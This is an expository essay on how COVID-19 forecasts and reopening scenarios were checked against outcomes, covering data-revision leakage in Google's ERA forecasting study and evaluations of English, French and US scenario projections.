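By 2025, AI systems could write complete forecasting programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Google called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model repeatedly rewrites a program, the system scores each version, and a search procedure selects which versions to develop further.

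In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, ERA forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024/25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA developed programs and selected one using data from the preceding six weeks. Its forecasts had an average weighted interval score (WIS) of 26, where lower is better, compared with 29 for the ensemble from the hub coordinated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

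*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) showed that the comparison was unfair. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the count for a given week can change considerably afterwards. ERA was run after the season with the corrected counts, while the hub teams had only the first, unreliable ones.

Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the latest count available at the time was later revised. The table gives the WIS of ERA's forecasts relative to that of the CDC ensemble, so a value below 1 means ERA did better.

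| Later revision of the latest count | Share of forecasts | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

The two sets of forecasts were equally good where revisions hardly changed the count. Of the 1,430 combinations of state and week, the nine with the largest absolute revisions accounted for a fifth of the total difference between them. One forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28% of it, because reporting is especially unreliable over the holidays.

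Bracher and Funk conclude that revised data explain nearly all of the 11% improvement. The table supports this less fully than they suggest, since ERA was also 8% better where the latest count changed by only 1% to 5%. But they sorted the forecasts only by how much the latest count changed, and revisions to earlier weeks could also have helped ERA. When they sorted by absolute changes instead, ERA was only 2% better across the three groups with the smallest revisions, which made up about 60% of the forecasts. Aygün and colleagues also found that ERA's versions of existing models beat the originals in six of eight cases, but revised data probably affect that result too.

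Any retrospective test can go wrong if it gives a model data that was not available on the forecast date. Massey and colleagues guarded against this by giving ETS+ARIMA only the data that COVIDici had on that date. The safest test is to submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

Google's team used a revised system to forecast COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) in real time during the 2025/26 season. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that the system consistently matched or outperformed the CDC hubs' ensembles. Bracher and Funk, who had found the fault in the first study, call its real-time performance convincing and write that it topped the rankings for all three diseases. Google Research had placed it "at or near the top" for influenza and COVID-19 in *Four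 ways Google Research scientists have been using Empirical Research Assistance* (April 2026), and noted that RSV had no public ranking.

Nicholas Reich, who runs the two public rankings, consulted on the project and coauthored the paper with Martinson. His involvement would matter more in a retrospective study, where researchers choose the data and the comparison once the outcomes are known.

The revised system also combines several machine-written programs that use different methods, whereas the 2024/25 version selected a single program for each period. The revised system's success may therefore come partly from averaging, which also made the human teams' ensembles hard to beat.

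## Checking reopening scenarios against what happened

Researchers can check a two-week forecast two weeks later, but they may never be able to check a reopening scenario, because governments often choose another date, people behave differently than expected, or a new variant arrives.

Modellers projected many scenarios with restrictions in place, and it is sometimes possible to estimate how wrong a scenario was even if its conditions never came true. Some critics nevertheless conclude that nobody can test such scenarios. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2025) argues that modellers typically projected only what would happen without a policy, which made their warnings "non-falsifiable" once a government had adopted the policy. This is true of the most famous warnings, such as the 510,000 British deaths projected in *Report 9*.

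### Why a good model can look bad

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between a projection and the outcome into two parts:

```
projected − observed =   (projected − what the scenario would really have produced)
                       + (what the scenario would really have produced − observed)
```

The first bracket is model miscalibration, the error that would remain if events had followed the scenario exactly. The second is scenario deviation, the difference caused by events departing from the scenario. Howerton and Lessler argue that miscalibration matters more for judging a model, because ministers choose between the scenarios as the modellers described them.

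Suppose that hospitals admit 100 patients a day on 1 June, and three models project admissions on 13 July if the lockdown ends on 1 June. The government instead ends it on 15 June. For simplicity, assume no lag: admissions fall at a rate of 0.033 a day until the lockdown ends and grow at 0.05 a day afterwards. On 13 July hospitals admit 255 patients. If the lockdown had ended on 1 June, they would have admitted 817.

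| | Growth rate assumed after reopening | Projected admissions | Gap from the actual 255 | Part due to the date | Part due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 817 | +562 | +562 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.022 | 252 | −3 | +562 | −565 |
| Model C | 0.06 | 1,243 | +988 | +562 | +426 |

Model A looks terrible even though it is perfect. Model B looks almost perfect, but ministers relying on it would have expected 252 admissions a day from a reopening that would really have led to 817. To expose such cases, Howerton and Lessler add the absolute values of the two parts. The total is 562 for model A, 988 for model C and 1,127 for model B, which now ranks last.

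Rerunning each model with the real reopening date exposes Model B's error. The model then projects 117 admissions, which is off by 138. This is only a quarter of its error for 1 June, because the wrong growth rate compounds for 28 days instead of 42 and starts from fewer patients. A model's error under the real conditions is therefore a poor guide to its error under the conditions ministers were considering.

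### Estimating the model's share of the error

Howerton and Lessler describe three ways to estimate miscalibration:

- **Keep only the closest scenarios.** The evaluator compares the outcome with those scenarios whose assumptions turned out nearly right, and ignores the others.
- **Model the errors.** The modeller reruns the model under the real conditions in many places. The evaluator then works out how the error varies with the condition, such as vaccination coverage, and reads off the error at the value the scenario assumed.
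- **Estimate the missing outcome.** The evaluator uses the real outcomes in many places to estimate what each place would have seen under the scenario, for example with a regression of hospital admissions on vaccination coverage across US states.

A test of three evaluation methods used simulated epidemics in 50 places, where the true error could be calculated. The models projected the size of the epidemic for vaccination coverage of 30% and 50%, and actual coverage fell in between. Keeping only the closest scenario gave biased results, because the remaining difference between that scenario and actual coverage was either mistaken for model error or hid it. Modelling the errors gave a distribution statistically indistinguishable from the true one in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the missing outcome did so in 10 of 20. The test conditions were favourable, with perfect data and models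 that had roughly the right structure.

Howerton and Lessler usually prefer estimating the missing outcome to modelling the errors. Modelling the errors works better when the outcome depends on something a regression handles badly, such as herd immunity, but it relies on modellers rerunning their models honestly after they know what happened.

Both methods need places that differ in the condition being tested, which makes them hard to apply to reopening dates. England ended its restrictions everywhere on the same day. American states reopened at different times, but a state may well have waited longer because its admissions were rising, and a simple regression would then confuse the effect of the reopening date with its cause. The remaining method, which uses the scenarios closest to what happened, is the one Howerton and Lessler recommend least. All the evaluations of real projections described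 below rely on some version of it.

### Six sets of projections for England

The University of Warwick group projected the effects of England's 2021 reopening six times between February and October. In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022) checked these projections against actual admissions, occupied beds and deaths up to December. They measure caution by the Warwick model's behaviour parameter, which covers both legal limits on meeting and voluntary precautions.

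| Projections of | Errors that pushed them up | Errors that pushed them down | Actual admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Too little caution, vaccine protection too low | No Delta variant, vaccine roll-out too fast | Inside very wide intervals, near the medians |
| 29 March | Too little caution | No Delta, roll-out too fast | Inside the intervals until late August |
| 4 May | Too little caution | No Delta | Above the median, mostly inside the intervals until September |
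| 8 June | Too little caution, vaccine protection too low | Fading immunity left out | Below the main projection |
| 6 July | Mass isolation after app alerts left out | Football gatherings left out | Mostly inside the combined range of seven scenarios |
| 12 October | | October rise not yet visible, no Omicron | Above the projections |

The February projections came before anyone knew how well the vaccines worked against the Alpha variant or how many people would accept them. The scenarios that best matched people's later behaviour predicted about the right number of admissions and occupied beds, but too many deaths. The group attributes this overestimate to better treatment in 2021.

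The March projections fit best. In the version that made transmission 10% lower in August than in winter, the median followed actual admissions closely until just before the peak in late July. Yet the model included only the Alpha variant, and the group later estimated that Delta spread 67% more easily than Alpha (confidence interval 44% to 95%). The close fit was possible because people mixed much less than the model assumed, and these cancelling errors make the projections look much like model B. For the errors to cancel, people's caution had to keep transmission about 40% below the assumed level, even before allowing for Delta's partial escape from the vaccines.

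In May the same two errors no longer cancelled out. The median projection showed admissions staying roughly level until the last restrictions ended, but actual admissions began to rise in May and early June. The group had expected Rt to be close to 1, where small errors matter most.

By June the group had added Delta, but early data on the vaccines left a wide range of possible protection. Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, in *Road Map Scenarios and Sensitivity*, gave these projections for lifting the last restrictions on 21 June, with totals up to June 2022:

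| Assumed vaccine protection | Peak admissions per day | Total admissions | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1,760 (918–3,020) | 82,400 | 6,320 |
| Default | 2,850 (1,530–4,800) | 131,000 | 17,100 |
| Cautious | 5,990 (3,810–8,910) | 267,000 | 72,400 |

Projected deaths were more than 11 times as high under the cautious assumptions as under the optimistic ones. As in Imperial's model, a small difference in assumed vaccine protection against death had a large effect. Two doses prevented 99% of deaths from Delta under the optimistic assumptions and 93% under the cautious ones.

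None of these figures can be checked directly, because the government postponed the last step to 19 July, but the group had also modelled that delay. With the optimistic vaccine assumptions, which later studies supported, the model's 95% prediction interval contained actual admissions until September. However, the model produced a single wave that rose and fell, whereas actual admissions stayed on a high plateau for about four months.

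For the July projections, the group stopped assuming that people change their behaviour on the day the law changes. SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021) projected peaks of about 500 to 950 admissions a day if the return to normal took seven months, and 1,300 to 4,800 if it took one month. No scenario included the crowds at the European football championship or the subsequent "pingdemic", when the contact tracing app told many people to isolate. Cases then fell sharply. According to HFMA's *Covid-19 reader*, a health service finance news digest, SPI-M-O acknowledged in September that nobody had anticipated this fall. August admissions matched some of the scenarios, but bed occupancy and deaths were lower than projected. Keeling and colleagues attribute the lower occupancy to shorter hospital stays.

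In October the model instead underestimated admissions, because it projected that their recent decline would continue just before they rose again. By 3 November, according to SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021), admissions were close to the upper bounds of the autumn scenarios modelled by the three academic groups.

### Were the Warwick projections reliable?

Keeling and colleagues conclude that the projections reliably estimated medium-term trends in hospital admissions, with the data up to September 2021 generally inside the 95% intervals. They were judging their own model, and they say they made no rigorous statistical comparison. Instead, they looked at one of the main figures from each document and asked whether the projection was close enough to be useful.

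A generous reader could say that almost any of these figures matched what happened. The July range is 500 to 4,800 admissions a day, and the June document has three sets of vaccine assumptions for each reopening date. Choosing the optimistic set afterwards is legitimate when later vaccine studies support it, but ministers didn't know in June which set to believe. The six documents also mostly cover the same summer wave, so six rough matches are much weaker evidence than six independent successes would be.

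The explanation that people were more cautious than assumed is also uncertain, because the group inferred caution from the epidemic data, and errors elsewhere in the model can affect that estimate. Google's movement data matched the estimated caution closely in London but less well in the North West.

Better evidence comes from CoMix, a continuing survey of the number and type of contacts people make. According to SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement* (2021), contacts rose a great deal after shops and outdoor hospitality reopened in April 2021 but stayed broadly flat after indoor hospitality reopened on 17 May. The Warwick model of 8 June assumed that the May step would raise the reproduction number, before allowing for immunity, by about 30%, from 1.87 to 2.45 for Alpha. The survey is independent of the model and supports the group's explanation that the assumption about behaviour was wrong.

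The projections deserve more credit on the question ministers most needed answered, whether reopening would overwhelm hospitals. Admissions in England had peaked at 3,099 a day in the first wave and 4,134 in the second. Except in June, the Warwick documents generally suggested that reopening would not bring back such numbers, and it didn't. But projections that were right partly because two errors offset each other can't be called reliable. They left out the Delta variant and underestimated how cautious people would remain. If people had returned to their old habits as quickly as the March model assumed, Delta would have caused a much larger wave than that model projected.

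### Ten reports from France

Starck and Langevin, two independent researchers, searched for every medium- or long-term scenario report by the two main groups advising the French government, at the Pasteur Institute and the EPIcx laboratory. *Retrospective analysis of COVID-19 hospitalization modelling scenarios which guided policy response* (2023) compares 10 of the 37 reports they found from 2020 to 2022 with what happened.

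They excluded 13 reports because the assumptions did not match what happened. A report of 26 October 2020, for example, had no scenario with the national lockdown that the government announced two days later. President Macron described the report's worst case as unavoidable when he announced the lockdown, so one of the most influential French scenarios cannot be checked. They kept a report of 30 October, which included the lockdown. They also excluded duplicates, one report that was never made public, two whose assumptions were too uncertain to verify, two that projected only cases and four that covered only regions.

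Starck and Langevin removed scenarios with incorrect assumptions from the remaining reports, then took the highest and lowest remaining scenarios in each as the worst and best cases. The outcome was below the best case in six reports, between the best and worst cases in three, and above the worst case in one. For dates more than a month ahead, the middle scenario typically missed by about a third of the first-wave peak. For intensive care, the worst case typically missed by close to 6,000 beds, while the most ever occupied was 6,937. The best case usually missed by no more than 15% of the peak.

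The three reports whose scenarios covered the actual outcome were all updates, published within weeks of an earlier report that had been too pessimistic. On 26 July 2021, for instance, the Pasteur group projected peaks of 1,000 to 4,000 admissions a day. Ten days later it roughly halved those projections, and actual admissions followed the new best-case scenario.

This is good evidence that French scenarios were often too high, but weaker evidence of a built-in bias than the count of six out of ten suggests, because the ten reports cover only six episodes. The first report was too high in five of them, though in one of these, February 2021, actual admissions were only slightly below the best case. If scenarios were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five out of six would be too high by chance about one time in nine. The verdict on a further report, from January 2022, depends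 on which assumption about vaccines and Omicron was right, which the modellers and their critics dispute.

The selection method could also favour reports whose projections were too high. A government is likely to add restrictions if an epidemic grows faster than projected, which removes the report from the comparison, whereas the report stays in if growth is slower and no new restrictions follow. This effect may be small, because in both exclusions that Starck and Langevin give as examples, the government acted within three days, before anyone could know whether the projection was accurate.

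They also found four public comparisons in which the French modellers checked their own scenarios against outcomes, three of them for reports in the study's sample. Of those three, one matched the study's own comparison, another displayed a curve that was not in the original report, and the third left out the scenarios with less effective vaccines. The reports that modellers chose to assess had smaller errors than the rest. Warwick, by contrast, assessed all six of its documents, including the inaccurate ones.

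### Did the warnings change the outcome?

As with Austin's forecasts, a scenario may have been too high because the government or the public acted on the warning. According to SPI-M-O's summary, all three groups modelling England in July 2021 assumed in their central scenarios that people would not respond to rising infections.

Starck and Langevin excluded scenarios whose assumptions about legal restrictions were wrong, but they couldn't do the same for assumptions about voluntary caution. After the Omicron wave, French modellers wrote that admissions had been close to the scenario in which people cut their contacts by 20% in January 2022. The model was accurate if people really did cut their contacts that much, but otherwise the assumed 20% hides a bias in the model. Google's movement data showed no major change in those weeks, which is some evidence that people didn't.

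However, a 20% reduction in transmission is small enough to go undetected in such data but still matters. With a 3-day latent period and a 5-day infectious period, it lowers an Rt of 1.5 to 1.2 and the growth rate from 0.056 to 0.024 a day. After four weeks, new infections are 60% lower than they would have been. People can achieve this reduction without travelling less, for example by wearing masks or testing themselves before visiting relatives.

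A contact survey that ran before, during and after publication would be far more informative. If contacts fell, the modeller could rerun the original model with the measured contacts. If the rerun matched the hospital data well, the original error would have come from the assumption about behaviour. If it still overestimated the hospital data, the model itself would be biased.

Even a measured fall in contacts would not show that the projection had caused it, because people also react to news of a variant or to a neighbour in hospital. In England, contacts had not risen in the three weeks before Warwick completed its projections of 8 June, so those projections can't explain why the May reopening had so little effect. People may have been worried about Delta, or they may have needed time to resume old habits. The June projections could still have influenced behaviour later, and the government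 did postpone the next step of reopening.

Warnings can explain outcomes below the projection, but in October 2021 French admissions rose above the worst case and English admissions approached the top of their projected range. Reassuring scenarios might have encouraged people to relax, though it seems more likely that modellers in both countries underestimated the same autumn wave. A stronger test would compare reports that made headlines with reports the public never saw, which should be free of the bias if publicity caused it. Ten French reports are too few for that comparison.

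A model's accuracy also affects estimates of what lockdowns achieved. Researchers often calculate a lockdown's effect by subtracting what happened from what a model projects without it. Starck and Langevin point out that if the projection is too high, this method overstates how many people the lockdown kept from becoming patients. They also reject the defence that it is better to err on the side of pessimism, because if researchers studying the harms of lockdown exaggerated too, ministers would have to choose between two sets of inflated numbers.

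### The US Scenario Modeling Hub

The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub in the United States provides a larger test. It published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the same four scenarios, from 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Most rounds combined two levels of one uncertainty, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a variant spreads. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) compared the projections with the real figures in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*.

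The real value fell between the low and high assumptions for 14 of the 19 uncertainties that could be checked. New variants were a bigger problem for the scenarios. In half of the projection rounds, a variant that no scenario had included became dominant, on average 22 weeks after the projections began.

They then scored only the weeks before such a takeover, and only the one or two scenarios closest to reality. This left 31% of all scenario-weeks (one scenario-week is one week of one scenario). Keeping at most two scenarios out of four limits the share to half, so the low figure doesn't mean that the other 69% were far-fetched.

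For hospital admissions, the hub's combined projection had these results in the scenario-weeks that remained:

- Its 95% prediction intervals contained 80% of the real values. The intervals of a typical single model contained only 42%.
- Its weighted interval score was 39% better than that of a naive forecast.
- Its score was 41% worse than that of the US Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts. These had more recent data for most of the period, so a scenario for several months ahead could hardly be expected to win.

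Much of the difference in coverage comes from how the hub combined the models. It averaged the probabilities that the models gave to each outcome, leaving out the highest and lowest, so the combined interval widened when their projections differed. Taking the median of the models' intervals would have kept much of that disagreement out of the combined interval. Coverage of 80% is short of 95%, but it is respectable for projections that run for months, since EpiBeds' intervals were too narrow even two weeks ahead. However, the hub had the advantage of choosing its scenarios afterwards.

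The central projection was much less good at predicting increases, correctly projecting only 24% of the periods in which numbers rose, across cases, admissions and deaths combined. It missed both the timing and the size of the Delta wave, even though the scenarios assumed roughly the right transmissibility for the variant. Faster fading of vaccine protection and changes in behaviour during the quiet early summer probably contributed. The projections for the first Omicron wave were very good, perhaps because early data from South Africa were available and Omicron infected so many people despite earlier immunity that differences between states mattered less.

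If the scenario assumptions and the models were both sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have given the best projections. Howerton and colleagues found this in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, projections scored better for a scenario with less accurate assumptions, or for weeks after an unexpected variant had taken over, so the hub's projections were sometimes accurate even though their assumptions were not.

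The evaluation provides the least evidence about reopening itself. Several early rounds included scenarios for restrictions and how well people followed them, but the team found no data detailed enough to determine which of these had come true, so it treated them all as realistic.

Modellers can avoid this problem when they design the scenarios. Howerton and Lessler recommend defining each condition on a scale that someone will measure, and deciding how to evaluate the projections before making them. A scenario in which contacts reach 60% of their pre-pandemic level by 1 August can be compared with a contact survey in the autumn. If the scenario specifies only "moderate compliance", there is no measurement to compare it with, and the model's defenders and critics can decide afterwards what the term meant.
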